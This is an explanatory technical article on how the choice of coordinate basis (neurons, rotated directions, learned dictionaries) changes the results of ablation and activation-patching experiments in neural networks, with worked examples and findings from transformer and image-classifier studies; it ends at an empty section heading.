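# How the choice of coordinate basis shapes conclusions from ablation experiments

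## What is an ablation experiment, and what is a basis?

An ablation experiment measures what a part of a neural network contributes by removing it. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces part of its internal state with a value that carries no information about that input, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the output with that of the unmodified network. If the output barely changes, the part did little for this input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damaged layers, treats the loss of performance as a reasonable definition of importance. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), most studies that try to explain how networks work internally measure importance this way.

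Ablation experiments are appealing because they provide causal evidence. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier fires whenever a dog appears. That is a correlation, and the classifier might ignore the neuron. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Transparent AI* that removing the neuron and checking whether dog recognition gets worse tests a counterfactual, rather than just observing the network.

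The experimenter still has to choose what counts as a piece, because a network's internal state is a long list of numbers that can be divided in many ways.

### The internal state as vectors

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. This vector is the residual stream. It starts out as a learned representation of the token, its embedding, and each layer then adds two things to it. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. With x for the residual stream, a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, layer ℓ computes

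x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

so the stream is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. The attention output is again a sum, with one vector from each attention head. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model on which researchers have done much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token.

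The MLP also has an inner state. In the standard design,

z = σ(W₁x + b₁), m = W₂z + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times the width of the residual stream. The nonlinear function σ then acts on each entry separately to give z, whose entries are the neurons. The down-projection W₂ maps z back to d numbers, the MLP output m. An experiment can ablate entries of either z or m. Each entry of m is a weighted sum of the entries of z, so ablating one entry of m is quite different from ablating one neuron.

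### Directions, subspaces and the ablation formula

A direction is a vector v of length one, and the amount of a state h along v is their dot product. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. A set of directions is orthonormal if every pair meets at a right angle. In a space of d dimensions, d such directions form an orthonormal basis, and any state is the sum of its components along them. Rotating an orthonormal basis gives another orthonormal basis, so the same state can be fully described in infinitely many ways.

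In ablation work, a basis is the set of directions along which a researcher divides a state into parts. A component is whatever unit the researcher removes, whether a neuron, an attention head, a direction, a subspace, or an entry of a learned dictionary. The literature uses terms less precisely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" for neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements, and circuit nodes, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

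One formula covers most of these cases. Take k orthonormal directions and make them the columns of a matrix P. Then Pᵀh lists the amounts of h along those directions, and PPᵀh is the part of h that lies in their subspace. Ablating the subspace turns h into

h′ = h + PPᵀ(r − h)

where r is the replacement value. The formula takes out the state's own part in the subspace, puts in the corresponding part of r, and leaves everything at right angles to the subspace alone. With r = 0 it is a plain projection. With r equal to the average state over a dataset, it is the version in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Only the subspace matters, not the particular columns that span it, since rotating the columns among themselves leaves PPᵀ as it was.

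Ablating neuron i is the special case in which P is a coordinate axis, a single column with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Only the i-th entry of PPᵀ(r − h) can then be nonzero. It equals r_i − h_i, so the formula replaces h_i with r_i. For example, suppose a two-neuron state is h = (3, 1) and the replacement is zero. Ablating the first neuron gives (0, 1). Ablating the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 removes (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). Both ablations remove one dimension, but the diagonal ablation changes both neurons and flips the sign of one of them.

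The replacement can also be an activation from a run on a second input, a method called activation patching or an interchange intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of running a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", storing one component's activation, and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers Paris instead of Rome, that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Their formula for patching along a single direction is the one above with P = v and r equal to the state from the Eiffel Tower run. When P spans the whole space, h′ equals r, and this is called whole-state patching.

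The choice of second input determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from a sentence about the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum picks out the parts that store the prompt's language.

### Six ways to divide a state

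A model's architecture determines its neurons, and they form what is called a privileged basis because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents") in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of the behaviour.

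In code, the residual stream is also a list of coordinates, but the model's basic design gives these coordinates no special role. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers can still ablate the coordinates one at a time, and Arora and colleagues include them among the units they compare.

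Principal components are the directions along which a collection of states varies most, in order of variance. Elhage and colleagues computed them for token embeddings and found that, in models with a wide residual stream, the embeddings lay mostly in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions.

Fourier waves suit networks whose inputs are numbers that wrap around, as in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each coordinate of the state has twelve values, one for each hour, and these values are a sum of sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles, from zero to six, over the twelve hours. Ablating a frequency removes the part of the state that varies with the input at that rate.

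An optimiser can also pick the directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that patching it changes the output as changing some hypothesised variable would. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction in GPT-2 small that carries the position of a name in a sentence. The *Tuned Lens* paper instead finds the direction whose ablation most changes the predictions of a trained readout, then the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on for as many directions as needed.

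Learned dictionaries have more directions than the space has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B have eight directions for every dimension. These directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a dictionary is a basis only in a loose sense, and the formula above does not apply to it unchanged.

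### Scoring importance

A component's importance is the full model's score minus the ablated model's score. This score can be loss, accuracy or logit difference. Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct next token. Accuracy counts correct answers. Logit difference is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one.

Different measures of a model's performance can give different results. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). Each sentence introduces two people, say Mary and John, then has John hand over a drink, and stops just before the name of the recipient, Mary. Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name over the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names,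 but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. An ablation could plausibly reduce the logit difference greatly while barely changing accuracy.

Wang and colleagues were looking for a circuit, meaning a small set of components, with their connections, that carries out a behaviour. Theirs has 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test a circuit one can ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains, which is its faithfulness. Their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. One can also ablate the circuit itself and see how much remains without it, which is its completeness. Arora and colleagues put both on a common scale, with m for the score, M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for a model in which every candidate component is ablated:

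faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so a lower completeness score is better.

Completeness also has other meanings. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it still matches the full model whenever the same heads are removed from both. They found no large mismatch in their circuit when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they used a search that chose heads one by one to make the mismatch as large as possible, the largest gap was 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines completeness as the share of a behaviour that the identified components explain, so a high score is good under this definition.

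### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. Ablating a circuit tests whether it is necessary, and ablating the rest of the model tests whether it is sufficient.

Whether a behaviour needs a component and whether that component can produce the behaviour alone are separate questions. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both inputs (an AND gate), removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, but neither can produce it alone. If one input is enough (an OR gate), either can produce the behaviour alone, and removing just one has no effect. Ablating components one at a time therefore finds both inputs to the AND gate but misses both inputs to the OR gate.

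Real models contain something like the OR gate. In the IOI circuit, three heads called Name Mover Heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been mostly inactive took over the copying. The Name Mover Heads barely matter by the test of necessity, even though they copied the name in the intact model.

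There are two ways to test sufficiency, and they can give different results. One is to ablate everything outside the component. The other is to run the model on a corrupted input, patch in the component's activation from a clean run, and see whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean activation already contains the result of the head's copying. If everything else were ablated, the neuron would receive no useful input and the model would not produce "Prize".

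### The network and the way it was divided

An ablation score depends on many decisions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six for circuits: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. No two of the seven published studies they compared made the same six choices.

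How finely we divide a network, and along which directions, can completely change what an ablation appears to show. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a unit that separates function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of information). The paper concludes that training had spread the distinction over many units, so that no single one was necessary, rather than that the model doesn't use the distinction. It recommends ablating directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that studying neurons one by one will not help if the network keeps its information in subspaces that do not line up with them.

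Switching to learned directions does not settle the matter either, because the features an SAE finds are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, 2026). *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. It notes that ablating single neurons assumes that single neurons are the right causal units, and that working with a dictionary assumes that it has recovered the model's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. If these assumptions can fail, it is difficult to tell which published findings describe the network, and would hold up under another choice of directions or replacement value, and which describe how researchers divided it.

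## Why does changing the basis change the scores?

Each ablation score is for a particular direction, so dividing a state along different directions gives different scores. When an ablation changes the state only slightly, fairly simple linear algebra determines how much the scores can differ and what stays the same. The effect can be shown with just two neurons.

### One network, three sets of scores

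Let s and t be two independent signals, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. One neuron holds s + t, the other holds s − t, and the network outputs half their sum:

y = ½[(s + t) + (s − t)] = s

Both neurons carry t, but it cancels in the output. If an experimenter sets the first neuron to zero, the output becomes ½(s − t), which differs from s by ½(s + t). This difference is 0 when the signals have opposite signs and ±1 when they agree, so the mean squared error is 0.5. Zeroing the second neuron instead also gives 0.5. By these scores, the two neurons contribute equally to the output.

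We can also divide the same state along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are the neuron axes turned by 45 degrees. The state's component along the first diagonal is √2·s, and its component along the second is √2·t. Ablating the first diagonal leaves the state (t, −t), so the output is always 0 and the mean squared error is 1. Ablating the second leaves (s, s), so the output is still s and the error is 0.

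The error is ½(1 + sin 2θ) for a direction at angle θ from the first neuron's axis, and ½(1 − sin 2θ) for the direction perpendicular to that one.

| Rotation from the neuron axes | Error, first direction | Error, second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The network is the same in every row. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the paper that introduced DAS, gives a similar example. A small linear network rotates its two inputs before storing them, so searching for each input in a single hidden neuron fails. Undoing the rotation makes each hidden dimension equal to one input. The paper calls the initial negative conclusion "spurious" because it depended on an arbitrary choice of basis.

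### The effect of removing one direction

In the general case, let z be the score of interest, such as a logit difference, as a function of the state h at one site, with all later layers recomputed. Let w be the gradient of z, the list of rates at which z changes with each coordinate of h. Let D = r − h be the displacement from the actual state h to the replacement value r.

Ablating a single direction v moves the state by (v·D)v. If the step is small, z changes by approximately

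(w·v)(v·D)

The first factor is how strongly the rest of the network reads v, and the second is how far the ablation moves the state along v. If either is zero, v scores zero. This happens when no later layer reads v, even if the state varies widely along it, or when the state already matches the replacement along v, even if later layers read v strongly.

Averaging over inputs gives

mean effect of v = vᵀMv, with M = ½(E[wDᵀ] + E[Dwᵀ])

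Here wDᵀ is the matrix whose (i, j) entry is w_i·D_j, and M is the symmetric part of its average. Only the symmetric part affects the result, because vᵀAv = vᵀAᵀv for any square matrix A. An effect here is a change in z, so the importance of v, the drop in the score, is −vᵀMv.

For one input, the effects along the directions of a full orthonormal basis v₁, …, v_d add up to w·D, because the sum of (w·v_i)(v_i·D) is the dot product of w and D written in rotated coordinates. This total is also the first-order effect of replacing the whole state, and its average over inputs is the trace of M, the sum of M's diagonal entries. The total is therefore the same in every orthonormal basis, and changing the basis only changes how it is divided among the directions.

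The two-neuron network obeys this, but squared error can't show it. Squared error is at its minimum when the network is intact, so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no effect. The signed score z = s·y avoids this problem. It equals 1 when the output is right and falls as the output moves away from s, much as a logit difference would. Its gradient is (s/2, s/2), and zero ablation has the displacement (−s − t, −s + t), so every entry of M is −½ and its trace is −1. The mean drop for a direction at angle θ is ½(1 + sin 2θ), which matches the table. The formula is exact here because the network is linear. Squared errors add up to a constant in this example only because the state varies equally in all directions, and in general they do not.

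### The range of possible scores

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) worked out how much a single direction's effect can change as the direction rotates. They state their theorem for activation patching, where the displacement is the difference between a second run's state and the current one. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

To first order, the mean effect of one direction can take any value from the smallest eigenvalue of M to the largest, and only those values. (The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix M are the values of vᵀMv along its eigenvectors, an orthonormal basis in which M is diagonal.) For a subspace of k dimensions, the effect lies between the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues and the sum of the k largest. Whole-state patching gives the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

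The eigenvalues can have different signs, and this has an odd consequence. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the second input changes the state by (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Then

M = [1, ½; ½, 0]

with trace 1 and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between the gradient and the change of state gives 1.207, so the part does more than the whole. It can do so because it moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the network reads but the input never changed. The direction at right angles would undo that movement, and a patch along one direction leaves it out. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching does nothing at all and the halfway direction still has an effect of ½.

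How wide the range is depends on the angle between what the network reads and what the input changes. Suppose all inputs share one readout direction, as they nearly do just before the output when the task has only two possible answers. If the average change of state lies at an angle θ to that direction, the largest effect of a single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. On such tasks Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, in models that do not cap their logits. At that angle the formula gives about 3.3, which leaves plenty of room for a trained subspace to outscore the whole state.

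The argument holds for any replacement state r, not only one from a second run. The ablated state lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from h to r, and the proof only needs z to be smooth inside that ball. So the theorem covers ablation, with D equal to −h for zero ablation, the dataset average minus h for mean ablation, and another input's state minus h for resample ablation. The eigenvalues change with D. The measured angles do not transfer to ablation because Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching, and they caution against reading their numbers as ablation results.

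D can strongly affect the scores. In mean ablation, the displacements average to zero by construction. If the gradient is also the same for every input, M is zero and every direction in every basis has a mean effect of zero, even when ablating it changes individual outputs a lot. A score that depends on the correct answer, such as s·y, can have a nonzero mean effect because its gradient changes sign with the answer.

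### Spreading the scores evenly or piling them up

The theorem bounds one direction at a time. The Schur–Horn theorem describes which complete sets of scores some basis can produce. Carlen and Lieb (2009), in *Short proofs of theorems of Mirsky and Horn on diagonals and eigenvalues*, give the condition for a symmetric matrix. An orthonormal basis with a given set of scores exists exactly when the scores and the eigenvalues have the same total and, for every k, the k largest scores add up to no more than the k largest eigenvalues. Issai Schur found in 1923 that any such set of scores must meet this condition, and Alfred Horn proved in 1954 that meeting it is enough. Although the theorem carries both names, the full statement first appeared in Horn's paper, according to *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007).

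A list of d equal numbers always passes this test, so some orthonormal basis gives every direction the same score, the trace divided by d. To find it, we take one direction that scores above the average and one that scores below, and rotate the pair in the plane they span. The first direction's score changes continuously from its own starting value to the second's starting value, so at some angle it equals the average. We then set that direction aside and repeat with the rest. Carlen and Lieb recount a proof by Chan and Li that builds a basis for any permitted list of scores in a similar way, one plane rotation at a time.

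At the other extreme, one of the eigenvectors has the largest score that any direction can have, and the eigenvectors' top k scores add up to at least as much as the top k in any other orthonormal basis. In the two-neuron network, the diagonals are the eigenvectors and the neuron axes happen to be the equal-score basis.

The contrast becomes extreme in higher dimensions. For a single input, M has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, however large the state is, and the same holds for a dataset whose inputs all share one readout direction. In either case, the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small has one orthonormal basis in which at most two directions have any first-order effect, and another in which all 768 have the same effect, each 0.13% of the total. Two researchers using these bases could both measure correctly, yet one would report a localised mechanism and the other a distributed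 one.

The distinction is still meaningful because rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two inputs, where the network reads a different direction for each input and each input changes only the direction read for it. Both nonzero eigenvalues are then ½ and the trace is 1. No direction can account for more than half of the total, so no rotation can concentrate the effect in one direction. The network, the inputs and the replacement value together determine whether a computation can be localised, to first order, but whether it looks localised also depends on the basis.

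### Large displacements

All of this assumes that z changes roughly linearly between the original state and the replacement, but ablations are often not small. Zero ablation, for example, moves the state by its full length.

Attribution patching is a fast method that estimates the effect of patching a component from a single gradient. Its estimate is exactly the product w·D, so its errors give some idea of the damage. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared it with real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% of the range of true effects (Gemma 2 2B on a number-comparison task) to 69% (the small model Pythia-410M on factual recall). On the IOI task, one attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, which was too low by a factor of 4.4.

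The leading error is ½DᵀHD, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of z. Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from later layers. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was 2 to 66 times smaller and almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, so examining the neuron alone does not show whether its first-order score is accurate. Adding the second-order term usually helped, but in Pythia-410M on IOI it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the displacements were so large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the total error in GPT-2.

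Taking the gradient at the midpoint between h and r cancels the second-order error for whole-state replacement, but generally not for replacement along a single direction v. The remaining error is −½(v·D) vᵀH(D − (v·D)v), a product of the movement along v and the movement in all the other directions. The trace identity therefore first fails at second order, through interactions between movements in different directions.

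### Interactions between components

The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) writes the joint effect of any set of components exactly as the sum of the single effects, all pair interactions, all triple interactions, and so on. For n components, this sum has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, and a table of single-component scores contains only n of them. The single scores are enough for what *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls an ADDER gate, where the inputs add up, unlike in AND and OR gates.

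Interactions also get into the single scores themselves. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on the IOI task in two ways. They put the head's corrupted activation into a clean run, and they put its clean activation into a corrupted run. If a head had a fixed contribution, the two numbers would agree. For the Name Mover Head called L9H9, restoring it in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Corrupting it in a clean run cost only 0.294, which put it in twelfth place. The gap is an interaction term

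δ_headᵀ H̄ δ_rest

where δ_head is how far the head's output moved, δ_rest is how far everything that bypasses the head moved, and H̄ is the average curvature of the score between them. It vanishes when later layers respond linearly.

The size of this term depends a lot on the experiment. When the clean and corrupted prompts differed by a single word, as in subject–verb agreement, the two ways of patching ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On IOI in GPT-2 medium, with prompts that differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 toy transformers compiled from short programs, with each variable in its own orthogonal subspace. In 99 of them the interaction was essentially zero everywhere, so methods that look reliable on such toy models may not be reliable on trained ones.

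Groups of heads interact too, so ablating more heads can have a smaller effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, by replacing their activations with ones from prompts that contain no repeated name, lowered the logit difference by about 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads the same way lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, so whether those heads help the model depends on the state of the circuit.

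For individual neurons, the dependence can be quite regular. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models that judge statements true or false. They turned down the one or two neurons that account for most of the verdict and measured what later neurons and singular directions of the weight matrices contributed. These later contributions changed almost linearly between the neuron's normal value and its value on the opposite statement, and 68 of 81 had a slope reliably different from zero. Beyond that range, the response levelled off. One later neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed 2.1 against the correct verdict when the model was intact and 3.9 in favour of it after a strong enough reversal of the signal. Its score depends on another neuron's value, and an ordinary ablation measures that score at only one such value.

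### Redundancy

When components can substitute for each other, first-order scores may miss all of them. Suppose both neurons in the two-neuron network instead hold s, and the output is their sum, cut off at +1 and −1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at s, so both score zero. Removing the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 removes both copies of s, so the output becomes 0 and the mean squared error is 1. The neuron scores add up to 0 and the diagonal scores to 1, so the total is no longer the same in every basis. The gradient doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is zero wherever the sum is past the cutoff.

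Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a backup that stays dormant in the intact model can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score built from those quantities can tell them apart. A second measurement, made after the primary components are removed, can separate them. On IOI, removing the three Name Mover Heads and eight known backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven single ablations. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew once the Name Movers were removed identified the backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking from the intact model scored 0.665.

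Some heads labeled "backup" don't behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the IOI backup heads had nearly the same effect with or without the Name Movers, while the effect of a fourth, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without them. Ablating one head at a time can also miss heads outside the backup group. According to *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), L4H11, which helps detect the repeated name, has little effect when mean-ablated alone but contributes in combination with other heads.

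An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches this conclusion for edits to a network's weights, and adds that a successful patch does not show that a component is necessary. Removing components together can also mislead, because ablating two that cancel each other may have no effect. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counts a set of components as unimportant on an input only if *every* combination of them can be removed without changing the output.

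### Accuracy and overlapping directions

The identity fails for accuracy even in a perfectly linear network, because accuracy applies a threshold to z. In the original two-neuron example, we can count the output as correct if it has the same sign as s. If we rotate the basis by one degree, ablating the two directions gives mean squared errors of 0.52 and 0.48. But ablating the first direction cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, while ablating the second leaves it at 100%. Accuracy therefore makes an almost evenly shared computation look entirely localised. The threshold can also hide differences between directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that if patching the whole state already produces the target answer on an input, a direction that pushes the output twice as far scores no higher.

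The last requirement is that the directions meet at right angles. Ablating the first neuron gives an error of 0.5 and ablating the first diagonal gives 1, for a total of 1.5, but ablating the entire state gives only 1. The two directions overlap, so the sum counts part of the effect twice. Learned dictionaries always have this problem, so the scores of their features need not add up to the effect of the whole state, even when the network is linear.

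## Are neurons more important than arbitrary directions?

The first-order algebra gives no reason to prefer one basis to another. However, the architecture gives a reason to prefer the neuron basis, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such step, so the architecture doesn't favor any basis there. Trained networks only partly follow this distinction between neurons and the residual stream.

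### What the activation function fixes

ReLU, a simple and common activation function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Take two neurons with inputs u, and let R rotate those inputs by 45 degrees. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, some matrix B could make up for the rotation on the other side of the ReLU, so that

ReLU(Ru) = B·ReLU(u)

for every u. No such B exists. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, −1) both give (1, 0) after the ReLU. If we rotate them first, they become (0.71, −0.71) and (0, −1.41), and the ReLU turns these into (0.71, 0) and (0, 0). B would have to send (1, 0) to two different places.

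In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices can be applied either before or after an activation function with the same result. For ReLU, these matrices reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid function, they can only reorder the neurons. The researchers also transformed one layer of a small image classifier just before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network lost far less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

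We can still rotate the neurons' outputs z after the activation function, because W₂z = (W₂Rᵀ)(Rz) for any rotation R. Later layers can therefore read any direction of z as easily as they can read a single neuron. The architecture treats neurons specially when computing them, but that doesn't determine whether the rest of the network relies on them individually.

### Concepts and units in image classifiers

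Researchers first debated this question for image classifiers, where a "unit" is usually a feature map, the output of one filter at every position in the image. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested an earlier claim that single units are no more interpretable than random combinations of units. They examined the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with hand-labelled regions for 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as a concept detector if its overlap with the best-matching concept (intersection divided by union) was above 0.04.

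Then they applied a random rotation to the 256 units and again counted the distinct concepts that had a detector. The count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, so the test measures only how well the concepts line up with the axes.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on newer networks. Rotation lowered the share of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU. It did not lower the share in a ResNet-50 without that ReLU or in ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point. This is fairly direct evidence that the activation function aligns concepts with units.

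### The dispute over selective units

A unit can match a concept without mattering to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the two properties in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet (a thousand classes). They scored how selective each unit was for its favourite class:

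selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1. Units were then set to zero and the rise in loss was measured.

Selectivity predicted a unit's importance poorly. Its rank correlation with the damage from ablation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. On ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating the others. Results were similar for mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built on highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm the network.

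Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. One unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Zeroing it lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy averages all 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

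Effects like the bed unit's were common. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablating the unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units did almost nothing.

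The two studies agree on the facts. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating more selective units causes smaller drops in overall accuracy, and found that it causes larger drops in accuracy on the worst-hit class. Whether a selective unit is "important" therefore depends on whether we measure overall accuracy or accuracy on the worst-hit class.

Later work found the same pattern for groups of units. In a scene classifier studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing 4 of a layer's 512 units cut accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing 20 units cut ski-resort accuracy to 53.5%, but accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Redundant units can be hard to detect even from class-by-class accuracy if they are removed one at a time. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*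 (2019), a small digit classifier misread most sixes only after the researchers removed both of two units.

### Ablating random directions

The largest drop in any class is the maximum of hundreds of noisy numbers, so it will be fairly large even for a direction that does nothing in particular. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a single changed answer changes that class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues therefore ablated random directions as a baseline.

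One way to ablate a random direction is to multiply a layer's units by a random rotation, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotate back. Without the zeroing, the inverse rotation restores the state exactly, so the rotation alone does not reduce accuracy. This was done in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and in the last stage of ResNet18, for as many random directions as there were units.

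In both networks, ablating units reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than ablating random directions did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but Zhou and colleagues had to magnify the overall-accuracy scale a thousandfold to make the gap visible. They plotted both comparisons as curves and didn't give numbers for the gaps.

We should expect part of this result from the linear algebra. A random direction always belongs to some random orthonormal basis, so its expected first-order effect is the trace of M divided by the number of units, which is also the average effect of a unit. When ablations are small, neurons therefore can't have a larger average effect than random directions. Their effects can only be more unequal, with a few large and many small. Such unequal effects would produce roughly the observed pattern of a tiny gap in overall accuracy and a clear gap in the worst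 class.

Random directions are also easy to outscore. Suppose a single direction in a layer of 256 units carries the whole effect and scores 1. A random direction then scores 0.004 on average, and the best of 256 random directions scores only about 0.035. A neuron that scores 0.1 outscores them all but still misses nine tenths of the effect. The comparison can therefore show that the neuron basis is not arbitrary, but not that neurons are the best units to ablate or that the network computes with them one at a time.

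Comparing neurons with random directions also leaves open why a neuron scores high. Its direction may matter, or ablating it may simply move the state further. Zeroing a neuron with a large activation moves the state a long way, whereas a random direction mixes large and small activations, so ablating it moves the state by a more typical amount. Comparing neurons with random directions whose ablation moves the state equally far would separate these explanations.

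The advantage of neurons also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout on the fifth layer, which turned off a random half of its units at each training step. This greatly reduced both the worst-class drop for all units in that layer and the number of interpretable units. Dropout had spread the class information across units, but it also lowered accuracy by 2%.

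### Rotating the residual stream

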